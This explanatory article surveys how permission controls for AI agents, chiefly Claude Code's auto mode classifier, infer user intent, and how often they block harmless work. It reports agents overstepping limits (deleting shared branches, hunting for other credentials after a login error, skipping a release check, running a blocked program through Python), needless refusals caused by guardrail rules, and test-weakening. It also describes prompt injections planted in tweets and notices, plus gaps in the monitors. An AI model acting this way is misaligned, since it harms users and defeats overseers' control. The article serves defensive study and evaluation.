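A shop's website has to infer a visitor's purpose from a network address, a browser and perhaps a signature. A control in the agent's own harness has better evidence because it can compare each tool call with the user's request. It still can't observe intent directly, so it must infer from text and tool calls whether the user would want the next call to run.

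### Four things that "intent" can mean

Programmers keep separate versions of their code in "branches", some only on their own computers and others on a server the whole team uses. Suppose a user has twelve branches on her computer and the team's server has forty, and she tells a coding agent to "clean up my branches".

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes three senses of intent and adds a record that a server can enforce. The right-hand column applies the paper's definitions to this request.

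| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed intent | What the user said in a trusted message | "Clean up my branches" |
| Inferred intent | A program's interpretation of that message | Perhaps "delete the branches she has finished with, on her computer and on the server" |
| Authorised intent | The part of the interpretation that existing permissions and policy allow | The same, except for any branch the team has protected |
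| Intent certificate | The limited, short-lived record that the server checks calls against | List the branches, but delete none yet |

The certificate is the narrowest of the four here because the request is vague. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, an ambiguous request can't authorise immediate execution. The server would let the agent list the branches, and would then issue a second certificate for deleting the ones the user picked.

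Certificates are useful because organisations tend to give agents broad credentials that cover many different jobs. This agent's credential might allow it to delete almost anything on the server. If *u* is the user's request and *a* is the application making the calls, Zhu and Wang require that

$$\mathcal{P}_{session}(u) \preceq \mathcal{P}_{static}(a),$$

where the symbol in the middle means "permits no more than". A certificate can remove permissions for the length of one request but can never add any. The server hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover and checks the details of calls to the rest. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, the user asks for a new entry with the amount 23.50, and the server rejects a call that gives the amount as 2350.

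A bad interpretation can still cause damage within these limits. If the program reads "my branches" as "our branches", the certificate might cover all forty branches on the server, and the credential would allow it. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that their method confines an agent to the request only if the certificate is accurate. In their end-to-end tests with language models, no unsafe action ran to completion. The system did accept some unsafe authority, scoring 0.09 to 0.27 on their measure, but only in drafts that never ran. An extra normalisation step removed those drafts but substantially reduced useful work.

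### The user, the agent and the attacker

All of these definitions concern the user's intent, but the agent may be pursuing a different goal, possibly one supplied by an attacker. In the branch example, the user wants to tidy up her own work. The agent might decide to remove every branch older than three months, including her colleagues'. Or an attacker might have planted an instruction in a project file telling the agent to delete the branch that holds the next release, an attack known as prompt injection. All three goals could produce the same kind of command.

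*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of an agent adopting an attacker's goal. A user asks the agent to read out one tweet. The tweet contains an instruction to block Amazon, eBay, PayPal and Shopify on the company network, and the agent proposes a network rule that would do so, although the user's intent hasn't changed.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

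- It is overeager, and does more than the user would approve in order to finish the job.
- It makes an honest mistake, for example by taking a shared branch for its own.
- An injected instruction has redirected it.
- It is misaligned, and pursues a goal of its own.

A control often doesn't need to establish which of these applies. Deleting a colleague's branch goes beyond "clean up my branches" whatever led the agent to try it, so the control can block the call by comparing it with the request. The agent's reasons matter more to whoever has to fix the agent afterwards. Comparing the call with the request is easier than inferring the agent's intent, but it depends heavily on interpreting the user correctly. It also doesn't help if the user has harmful intentions, in which case only the organisation's policy can prevent the action.

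### What a control can observe

The user's request is the only direct evidence of what the user wants, but people leave out whatever seems obvious to them. A request to "clean up" branches could mean deleting, merging or renaming them. Some requests aren't instructions, and Anthropic tells its classifier to treat "can we fix this?" as a question. The text may also come from someone other than the user. Zhu and Wang's server derives certificates only from the authenticated user's message, and treats attachments, web pages, the agent's memory and its earlier output as untrusted. Text the user pastes into the message is harder to separate from the user's own words.

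A control can tell what is about to happen from the proposed call if it can interpret that call. It learns almost nothing from a command to run `tidy.py` unless it also has the file's contents. Anthropic therefore instructs its classifier to judge a command by its effect rather than its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script, and it treats chained commands as one action.

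A tool call can be hard to judge even when its effect is clear. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) uses a banking task in which the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The correct call changes standing order 7 to 1,200. The notice also contains a planted instruction to change standing order 6 so that the money goes to the attacker. Both calls use the same tool, so a control that checks only tool names has to allow both or neither.

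The sequence of calls adds context that no single call contains. In one incident Anthropic describes, an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another, a check failed before a software release, and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. Searching a file or releasing software is routine, but doing so just after a refusal suggests that the agent is working around an obstacle. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several monitors that examine sequences, for example by checking the order of calls or following a value from one call to the next.

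Such monitors can connect only the calls they observe, so they may miss a harmful sequence that the agent splits between two services. They can also raise false alarms, because a programmer who asks an agent to find out why a login fails may well want it to search those configuration files.

The pace of calls is the easiest evidence to collect, because a program can count calls without analyzing their content. Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, tested a security-hardened version of OpenClaw, a popular program for running a personal agent. It includes a monitor that treats 60 or more requests a minute from one actor as anomalous. Metere's test program sent about 250 messages a second. The monitor flagged it, and the full system raised false alarms on 37,787 of 40,000 harmless messages, or 94%. With only the content checks on, there were no false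 alarms.

Metere, who appears to have developed the software, calls this correct behaviour under a load that no real deployment would produce. Chat messages may never produce such a load, but an agent that makes five harmless calls a second reaches 60 calls in twelve seconds. Such a monitor, like a rate limit, is useful mainly where speed is part of the harm, and it reveals very little about what a caller wants.

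A control can use the caller's identity to determine which permissions apply and who is answerable for the call. Some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey give each sub-agent a credential that it can narrow but not widen when it delegates work. However, one credential may serve many tasks and, like a signature on a web request, it stays valid if an attacker hijacks the agent. A credential can also leave out details of what the user allowed. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, but the credential records only a general permission to send mail. The mail service can then check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

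### How auto mode decides

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs the user's approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions instead. At launch, the classifier was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a special prompt.

Many actions skip the classifier. Claude Code always allows a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching code. It also allows actions that match the user's own rules, like one that permits a code formatter. When the user turns on auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest of these rules, such as permission to run any shell command or Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands through unchecked. Edits to files inside the project also skip the classifier, and the user can review them through version control, which records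 changes to the code.

The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new sub-agents and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Deleting a branch usually takes a shell command, so the classifier would check it.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no with a single token and is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions that pass the filter run. If the filter flags an action, the same model receives the same input again, with a final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. This second stage is meant to clear harmless actions that the filter flagged, and it can't catch anything the filter passed. It takes less computation than a separate check would, because the system can reuse almost all of the processing from the first stage.

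The prompt instructs the classifier to first compare the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, including mass deletion, sending internal data outside and switching off logs. The classifier then checks whether a narrow exception applies, such as one for installing a package the project already lists, and finally whether the user authorised the action. By default, it treats only the repository the user is working in as trusted, but users can add their company's own servers and services.

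Auto mode treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, even if it serves the user's goal. In the incident behind the branch example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match some of them and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic says auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user might have meant only the branches on their own computer. The same command would probably pass if the user had named the branches and the server.

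### Why the classifier doesn't read everything

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own prose and the results that tools return, even though both contain information about what the agent is doing and why.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't use it to persuade the classifier to allow an action. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a branch definitely belonged to her, and the classifier might accept this without good reason. Anthropic also removes tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. If a web page contains an instruction to send a file of passwords to some address, the classifier receives the agent's resulting call but not the page. It can block the call because the user never asked for passwords to be sent anywhere.

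Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on a test set of real overeager actions when it was also given the agent's messages and tool results, possibly because the transcript was longer and the agent's framing influenced the decision. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because without the request it could judge only whether an action looked dangerous. Anthropic published no figures for these alternatives, so the size of the differences is unclear.

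The choice of inputs also limits what the classifier can detect. In another incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster of computers, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The classifier receives the job's number in the call, but it can't determine whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because the same choice of inputs protects against injected text.

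The agent still reads the tool results, and an instruction in them may hijack it. A separate program therefore scans each result before the agent receives it and adds a warning if the text looks like an attack. To succeed, an attacker has to get past this scan, redirect the agent and make it propose a call that the classifier accepts as something the user wants.

Sub-agents create a further problem because they receive the main agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so anything the main agent delegates looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the user's real request is still available for comparison. It checks again when the sub-agent finishes, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it, and attaches a warning to the results if the sub-agent's actions look suspicious.

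When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If Claude Code is running without a user present, it ends the process.

### Mistaking a dangerous action for an authorised one

Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that auto mode let through, which made up 17% of a small test set. In most cases, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), and the agent force-pushed, which overwrites the recorded history of a branch. The classifier treated the instruction as permission, although the user hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the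 user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried changing the prompt to prevent such errors but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

Sharma and colleagues found how much weight auto mode gives to the user's words. To make the agent propose a particular call, they put an instruction in the system prompt, the text with which a developer configures a model. Auto mode then allowed some calls and blocked others. When they put the same instruction in the user's input, it allowed every call they presented. (They mention this only as a check on their method, and give no number of calls.)

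This is reasonable if the user wrote the instruction, since auto mode is meant to let people have what they ask for. But anyone else who can get text into the user's message may receive the same trust. The agent that sorts GitHub issues handles text written by strangers. If its harness copied an issue into the user's message, a classifier with this design could mistake a stranger's instruction for the maintainer's. The harness has to record who wrote each part of the input, because the classifier can't determine this independently.

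### Mistaking an authorised action for a dangerous one

StepGuard, a small model that Zheng and colleagues trained to check an agent's actions, often makes the opposite error. Unlike auto mode's classifier, it reads tool results as well as the request and the calls. Zheng and colleagues reviewed all 575 of its errors on five benchmarks and counted 307 false alarms and 268 misses.

| Type of false alarm | Number | Share |
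|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 134 | 43.6% |
| Suspicious material that the agent handled safely | 79 | 25.7% |
| Poor work mistaken for a safety risk | 64 | 20.8% |
| Other | 30 | 9.8% |

The largest group suggests that StepGuard gives too much weight to the kind of tool and too little to whether the user asked for it. The researchers class payment services and the command line as sensitive, but an agent can hardly do accounting or programming without them. A control with this fault would interfere most with the tasks where agents are most useful.

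In the second group, StepGuard reacted to something in the agent's surroundings rather than to what the agent did. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar case that it judged correctly. A user asked an agent to publish a trading signal for Tesla shares and to claim falsely that regulators were investigating the company for fraud. The agent published only the verified signal, and StepGuard allowed this harmless action despite the harmful instruction in the request.

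StepGuard's misses have more varied causes. It overlooked malicious intent in 53 of the 268 misses (19.8%). Three other causes account for 47 misses each: misunderstanding what a tool does, overlooking a breach of authorisation or privacy, and failing to connect risks that build up over several steps. These figures don't measure how often StepGuard errs in ordinary use.

Training can reduce the bias against sensitive tools. Zheng and colleagues added examples to StepGuard's training data in which an agent uses these tools for harmless work, so that the model couldn't treat a tool's name as a sign of danger. On one benchmark, this raised StepGuard's F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, from 69.2 to 75.2 out of 100.

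In both Auto mode's misses and StepGuard's false alarms, the control recognised a risky kind of action but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it, so better lists of dangerous commands wouldn't fix either problem.

### Permissions derived from the task

A control can instead determine what the task requires before the agent starts and block everything else. Zhu and Wang's certificate is one version of this, and Sharma and colleagues tested three others.

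- AC4A has a language model write a policy from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. The policy then stays fixed for the whole task.
- Progent also starts with a list of permitted calls but updates it as tool results arrive.
- CaMeL has a trusted planner write the steps as a program, kept apart from untrusted data. It then tracks where each value came from and checks it before a call runs.

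Sharma and colleagues compared these with auto mode and with Permission Assistant, a classifier that reads the user's request and one proposed call at a time. They used 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, chat and office work. For each task, they generated calls that the task needed or could reasonably include, along with calls it didn't need, and recorded which ones each control would allow. They also ran the tasks with and without each control.

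All figures below are for controls that used Claude Sonnet 5 to make their decisions. The last column weights each unneeded call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a private read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people.

| Control | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Legitimate calls refused | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
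| AC4A | 85.6% | 50.5% | 29.4% | 11.1% |
| CaMeL | 86.6% | 64.9% | 32.3% | 9.0% |
| Progent | 87.6% | 87.6% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
| Permission Assistant | 85.6% | 74.2% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Auto mode | 92.4% | 89.0% | 1.3–2.5% | 30.1% |

Auto mode refused the fewest legitimate calls but allowed about three times as much unneeded activity as the others. Part of that gap arises because auto mode is designed to prevent damage, and reading an irrelevant file causes none. But it would also have allowed the calls behind 74 of the 581 attacks that Sharma and colleagues could test it on, compared with 34 of 609 for Progent.

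The comparison is rough because auto mode's agent declined to propose some of the calls, so auto mode was scored on a smaller set. Auto mode was also built for programming rather than banking. AgentDojo's own checks confirmed only 27% of the labels showing which calls a task needed, and the rest come from Sharma and colleagues' rules.

The rent example shows why it's hard to write permissions in advance. The user didn't state the new rent, so the agent could learn it only by reading the notice. With Sonnet 5, AC4A wrote a policy that allowed both the correct amount, 1,200, and 0.01. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, its policy refused both. Auto mode and Permission Assistant accepted 1,200 and rejected 0.01. Neither had access to the notice when it decided, so they presumably judged whether the amount was a plausible rent, and might have accepted a wrong amount such as 1,250.

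Permissions can also be too broad because the agent's plan is broader than the task requires. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent could prepare a report either on the user's own computer or by sending a larger set of records to an outside service. If a control grants exactly what the second plan needs, it gives away more data than necessary. They suggest first comparing several adequate plans and choosing one that fits the permissions the agent already has.

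### When the task changes midway

Updating permissions during a task can tighten them. After the agent has read about one standing order, for example, Progent can limit later changes to that order. When Sharma and colleagues stopped Progent from revising its initial list, the share of unneeded activity it allowed rose from 10.3% to 16.0%, while the share of necessary calls it allowed hardly changed.

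But an update can also remove a permission that the agent still needs. Sharma and colleagues found 16 legitimate calls that Progent allowed at one point in a task and refused at another, although the task's requirements were the same at both points. An agent could therefore be refused a legitimate call just because it did its work in a different order.

A control that updates permissions also needs rules about whose information may change them. Zhou and Zhang distinguish resolving a choice the user left open from expanding the permission the user granted. If the user allows the agent to send a report to the company's contact at a partner firm, a trusted directory can identify that contact as Alice. If a document then contains an instruction to copy in Bob, he would be a new recipient, and only someone with the authority to approve that can add him. In the branch example, the server's records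 could show which branches the user created, but a note in one of the files couldn't authorise the agent to delete the release branch.

Sometimes the user changes the task. If she tells the agent to leave the server alone after all, auto mode's classifier will have her new message when it judges the next command. A policy written at the start would still permit deletions on the server until someone replaced it. Neither control can restore a branch the agent has already deleted. Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing a permission doesn't cancel a request a service has already received, and that recovery then depends on what the service can stop or undo.

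They propose authorising work in stages when nobody can fully specify the task at the start. The agent first gets permission to explore within limits, then looks for a plan that fits the permissions it has, and asks for more only if no such plan works. Zhu and Wang take a similar approach to a request to find duplicate records, show them to the user and delete the one she approves. Their first certificate covers only finding and showing the records, and the server issues the second after she has chosen. This works well if the user is there to answer. If she starts the job before going to bed, the agent can list the duplicates overnight but can't delete any until she replies.

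## How often are harmless actions blocked, and how much work is lost?

Published false positive rates for Claude Code's auto mode range from 0.4%, which Anthropic measured on its employees' everyday work, to 31.9%, which outside researchers measured on requests they had written to be hard to judge. Both may well be accurate, but neither measures how much work is lost, which also depends on how many calls a task needs and whether the agent can continue after a block.

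### Anthropic's own figures

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the auto mode classifier's fast first stage and for both stages together. It measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions, and misses on 52 overeager actions that Claude had actually attempted and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data outside, many of them disguised.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
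|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data thefts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, the first stage flagged about 850 of them and the second cleared all but 40. But the second stage also clears some dangerous actions that the first had caught. The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 overeager actions. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

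Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided which of the 10,000 calls were harmless, or say whether those calls include the file reads and edits that skip the classifier in normal use. If half of them were such reads and edits, the false positive rate among the calls the classifier checks would be closer to 0.8%.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this change came after the safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell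 from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic published no new false positive rate with these results, so outsiders can't tell whether the improved classifier also blocks more harmless work.

### A test built to be hard

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on requests where the user's goal is clear but the exact target or the risk may not be. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts covering four tasks in DevOps, the work of running software systems: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting unhealthy services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how explicit the request is, how many items it covers and how much is at stake. Requests to cancel a job, for example, range from naming the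 job to saying only that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

For each prompt, fixed rules determine which items the agent may touch, based on the ticket number, the owner and the environment. Other items with very similar names are off limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working in auto mode, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and Claude Opus checked each one against the rules.

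| Actions | Harmless ones blocked | Unauthorised ones missed |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 115 of 142 (81.0%) |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 0 of 42 | 51 of 51 |

### Where the difference comes from

Auto mode doesn't check edits to project files, and AmPermBench's simulated systems kept their records in such files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it edited the list of objects instead. This workaround accounts for 49 of the 51 unauthorised edits. Excluding all edits lowers the miss rate from 81.0% to 70.3%, about a sixth of the way to Anthropic's 17%.

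By contrast, the edits lower the false positive rate. Auto mode allowed all 42 harmless edits, so leaving them out raises the rate from 19.8% to 31.9%. Actions that never reached the classifier therefore don't explain any of the difference in false positives.

Whether the unchecked edits would matter elsewhere depends on what the files control. Changing a list in an ordinary project doesn't delete anything from a storage service, but Ji and colleagues point out that when a team manages its servers through configuration files, the edit itself may be the dangerous action.

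The choice of scenarios probably explains most of the remaining gap. Much of a programmer's day is spent on commands that few people would think dangerous, such as running tests. The harmless actions in AmPermBench delete, cancel or restart things, and are harmless only because the user allowed them. Auto mode blocked 9.2% of the harmless actions where little was at stake and 34.8% where the agent was working on production systems or other shared resources. Thirteen of the 22 false positives were service restarts.

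The scenarios also make unauthorised actions hard to spot. Cancelling one job looks routine whether or not the job belongs to the user, and the classifier doesn't receive the tool results that would show who owns it. When the request named a single target, auto mode missed 94.4% of the unauthorised actions, against 77.6% when the request covered a wide range of items. (Part of that trend comes from an uneven mix of jobs.)

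The two tests also label actions differently. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions were either refused by an employee or flagged afterwards. If an agent cancelled a colleague's job and nobody noticed, the case might never have entered that collection, whereas AmPermBench counts every such case. AmPermBench also treats "could use attention" as permission to cancel the job, so cancelling it counts as harmless. Auto mode has a stricter standard for consent, so some of the blocks that AmPermBench counts as errors may be what Anthropic intended.

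Simple labelling errors seem to matter less. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44, and all six disagreements were about file edits. Reversing those six labels would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

The figures don't show exactly how much of the difference comes from the scenarios and how much from the labels, and Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's. An operator whose agent mostly writes and tests code should probably expect a false-block rate closer to 0.4%, while one whose agent administers production systems should expect a much higher rate.

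### From one call to a whole task

Suppose a control wrongly blocks a share *p* of harmless calls, and a task makes *n* calls that the control checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Checked calls in the task | At 0.4% per call | At 8.5% per call |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 59% |
| 50 | 18% | 99% |
| 200 | 55% | Almost 100% |

At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a task with 200 checked calls has a 55% chance of at least one false block, and the average is 0.8 per task. The right-hand column gives the results for the first stage alone, which would interrupt nearly every task of moderate length. This helps explain why the second stage is used despite the extra misses it adds.

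Real errors aren't independent, because calls within a task tend to resemble each other. An agent that restarts production services makes the same kind of hard-to-classify call over and over, while an agent fixing a spelling mistake may never make one. Retries also make errors cluster. When auto mode blocked a restart in AmPermBench, the agent often retried the commands one at a time, so a single misjudgement could count as several false positives.

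Clustering changes which users false blocks affect. An average of 0.8 false blocks per task could mean that slightly more than half of all tasks have one or two, or that one task in twenty has sixteen and the rest have none. In the second case, most users would be satisfied, but the agent would be nearly useless to someone whose job consists of the blocked tasks, such as restarting services.

The only figure from ordinary use comes from the payroll software company Gusto, where Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. The share with a false block can't be higher than that. If each checked call had an independent 0.4% chance of being falsely blocked, sessions of only 26 checked calls would reach 10% from false blocks alone. Either Gusto's sessions are short, or its false blocks are rarer or more clustered than this calculation assumes. Anthropic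 presents the 10% as evidence that auto mode works "without slowing legitimate tasks", but establishing that requires knowing how many of the blocks were correct.

### What one false block costs

After a block, the agent tries a safer way, which Anthropic calls "deny and continue". According to Anthropic, a false positive then requires a single retry, and the agent usually finds another path. At 0.8 false blocks per task, the retries add an average of less than one call to those 200-call tasks. If every false block ended the session instead, more than half of the tasks would fail.

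Blocking a harmless action loses less work when the agent has another way to do the task. For example, an agent blocked from posting a debugging script on a public site can keep the script in the project, and the user loses nothing. A false block does the most damage when it stops the action the user asked for, such as restarting a service, because the agent has no safer way to do it.

Auto mode gives up after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. With independent errors at 0.4%, three false blocks in a row would happen in about one 200-call task in 80,000. But the second attempt usually resembles the first. If each retry had an even chance of another false block, nearly one task in five would reach the limit. (The even chance is only an illustration, as nobody has published the real figure.)

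The limit of twenty blocked calls doesn't grow with the length of the session. If 0.4% of harmless calls are blocked, an agent that does nothing wrong reaches the limit after about 5,000 checked calls on average. Anthropic now returns the session to manual approval at that point. A user who is asleep can lose a night's work, while one at the keyboard loses little.

For these reasons, the share of calls a control refuses is a poor predictor of the share of tasks that fail. In the comparison by Sharma and colleagues described earlier, Progent refused more than twice the share of legitimate calls that Permission Assistant did, yet only Permission Assistant reduced the number of tasks completed. The tasks may not have needed some of the calls that Progent refused.

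AmPermBench gives a similar result. The agent safely completed 38 of the 128 tasks without permission checks and 42 with auto mode. The restart tasks had the most false blocks and the largest gain, from 14 to 19 of 32. Ji and colleagues credit the gain to auto mode stopping unauthorised restarts, but their table lists only one correct block among those tasks, which can't account for five extra successes. They ran each prompt once per setting, so much of the gain may be chance.

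### When a block ends the task

The link between blocked actions and lost work is simpler when a block usually stops the whole job. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails on agents that control a simulated household robot in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They gave the agent 300 safe chores and recorded how many each guardrail interrupted and how many the agent finished. Without a guardrail, an agent using GPT-4o finished 64.8% of the chores.

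The last column below is a simple prediction based on the assumption that every interrupted chore fails and the rest succeed at the usual rate of 64.8%. The Llama Guard and EMBGuard figures are for the versions that check the robot's plan.

| Guardrail | Safe chores interrupted | Chores finished | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 3.4% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Llama Guard, text and image | 11.7% | 57.9% | 57.2% |
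| EMBGuard, text and image | 19.4% | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama Guard, text only | 21.7% | 53.0% | 50.7% |
| EMBGuard, text only | 31.1% | 45.8% | 44.6% |
| RoboSafe | 91.0% | 11.3% | 5.8% |

The prediction is within about two percentage points for every guardrail except RoboSafe, which can propose a corrected action after it intervenes. RoboSafe let 9.0% of the chores run without interruption, but the robot finished 11.3%, so it must have completed at least a few after an interruption. Proposing a correction is similar to deny and continue, but it saved only a small part of the work.

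RoboSafe also gave the strongest protection. Under attack, the harmful outcome occurred in 5.8% of runs with RoboSafe, compared with 47.7% without a guardrail and 35.6% with AgentSpec. The guardrail that lost the least work also stopped the least harm, although the other four don't follow a consistent order between it and RoboSafe.

Completion rates don't measure delay, because a chore that finishes late still counts as finished. Wang and colleagues found that RoboSafe made the agent take about 4.5 times as long on average to do the safe chores, while two other guardrails, RoboGuard and MADRA, made it take about 2.8 and 2.7 times as long.

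### What programming agents lose

Coding agents come with security settings that users can switch on or off. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) measured how these settings affect 23 programming tasks in six harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. All six ran the same model, GLM-5.2. Each task's environment contains planted instructions or other traps, and separate automatic checks record whether the agent did the requested work and whether the attack had its intended effect.

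The table combines results from the harnesses that could run with a given setting both off and on. An allowlist names the commands an agent may run, and a denylist names those it may not. "Project trust" means refusing to load instructions and programs from a folder the user has marked as untrusted.

| Setting | Work checks passed, off → on | Attack effects achieved, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | 69.8% → 35.8% | 8.3% → 0.8% |
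| Network isolation | 90.9% → 66.4% | 57.1% → 0.8% |
| Project trust | 100% → 80.0% | 75.3% → 40.3% |
| Prompt-injection filter (one harness) | 85.0% → 83.1% | 26.7% → 23.3% |
| Command allowlist | 99.2% → 97.7% | 98.1% → 50.0% |
| Path restriction | 81.6% → 81.9% | 95.0% → 46.9% |
| MCP permissions | 73.3% → 73.9% | 82.2% → 54.2% |
| Command denylist | 94.6% → 99.8% | 41.7% → 1.3% |

The two settings that block the most work remove an ability the task needs. Agents lost 162 work checks under network isolation, and 161 of those checks required the network. They lost 367 under read-only mode, which prevented nine attack effects. Nearly all of the lost checks required the agent to save a change, so an operator who had read the task description could have predicted the loss.

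The 80% average pass rate for project trust is misleading. Four of the five harnesses passed every work check, while Gemini CLI refused to start in an untrusted folder and failed all 40 of its runs.

The denylist improved the work only because there was an attack to stop. The planted instructions led some agents to copy a secret signing key into their reports, which made the reports invalid. Blocking the copy accounted for 15 of the 29 extra checks that the agents passed. Without an attack, a denylist can at best leave the work unchanged.

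The allowlist disrupts little legitimate work, but it also lets a good deal of harmful activity through. In one run, Qwen Code's allowlist rejected an unauthorised program, and the agent then started the same program through Python, which was on the list. The run passed all the work checks, and the attack fully succeeded.

Zhu and colleagues also compared approving every action automatically with sending permission requests to a second model for review. Review reduced attack effects from 95.6% to 29.2%, but the share of work checks passed also fell, from 95.4% to 77.1%. Every harness used the same reviewer and the same agent model, yet the loss of work varied widely. The work-check pass rate fell by 44.6 percentage points in Qwen Code but rose slightly in Claude Code. In Gemini CLI it fell by only 2.3 points, while attack effects dropped from 100% to 3.3%. The amount of work lost to review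 probably depends a good deal on which requests the harness sends to the reviewer and what the agent can do after a refusal.

### Losing work without blocking anything

Guardrails that only advise an agent can also lead to lost work. In *AGENTGUARD* (2026), Dai and Wang turned 461 records of coding agents' failures into 15 rules, which the agent reads when they seem relevant but no software enforces. One rule is not to weaken a failing test unless changing the test is part of the task.

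The researchers ran Claude Code, using Claude Haiku 4.5, on 100 new tasks, three times with the rules and three times without. Each task combines legitimate steps with one planted bad step, such as an unsafe request or a command that doesn't exist.

| Outcome, out of 300 runs | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a limit or made an unsupported claim | 207 (69.0%) | 80 (26.7%) |
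| It handled the planted step correctly | 75 (25.0%) | 188 (62.7%) |
| It finished all the legitimate work | 147 (49.0%) | 126 (42.0%) |
| It needlessly refused or dropped legitimate work | 0 | 58 (19.3%) |
| It got everything right | 65 (21.7%) | 105 (35.0%) |

The fall from 49% to 42% isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.199), but the rules may still have caused a loss, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of three. The needless refusals are much harder to attribute to chance, with an interval of 12.7 to 26.7 points.

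Refusals can rise by 19 percentage points while completion falls by only seven because about half of the runs left legitimate work unfinished even without the rules, so some of the 58 runs with a refusal would probably have failed anyway. Three reviewers examined each of the 300 guarded runs and blamed the rules for lost legitimate work in 55 of them. The reviewers could tell which runs had the rules, which may have influenced their judgments.

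The rules were clearly worth having on these tasks, since the agent got everything right in 40 more runs with them than without them. But every task contained a planted bad step, and the rules would have less to prevent in everyday work. Needless refusals might also become rarer, because Dai and Wang describe agents that abandon feasible work after a rule is triggered. Only a test on tasks without planted bad steps could show which effect is larger.

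### How a score can hide the cost

Zhu and colleagues score agents by the share of checks they pass, so an agent can get a fairly high score without doing what the user wanted. One of their tasks asks for a repair that includes installing software packages from a registry. Claude Code passed 76% of the checks on this task with network isolation on, down from 96% with it off. In a typical run with isolation on, the repaired code worked on the agent's own machine, but the agent couldn't install the packages, which would be a failure for a user who needed them.

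Scores can miss partial restrictions in the same way. Suppose a guardrail lets an agent use a harmless file tool but not write files with it. A test that counts the tool as "allowed" records no false positive, even if the user asked the agent to save a report. To detect the failure, the test would have to check whether the report exists.

The false-block rate also depends on which harmless actions are counted. AmPermBench recorded 22 false blocks, which is 31.9% of the harmless actions that the classifier checked and 19.8% once the edits are included. Counting another 1,000 harmless file reads, which auto mode always allows, would have lowered the rate to 2.0% without changing how much work the agent lost.

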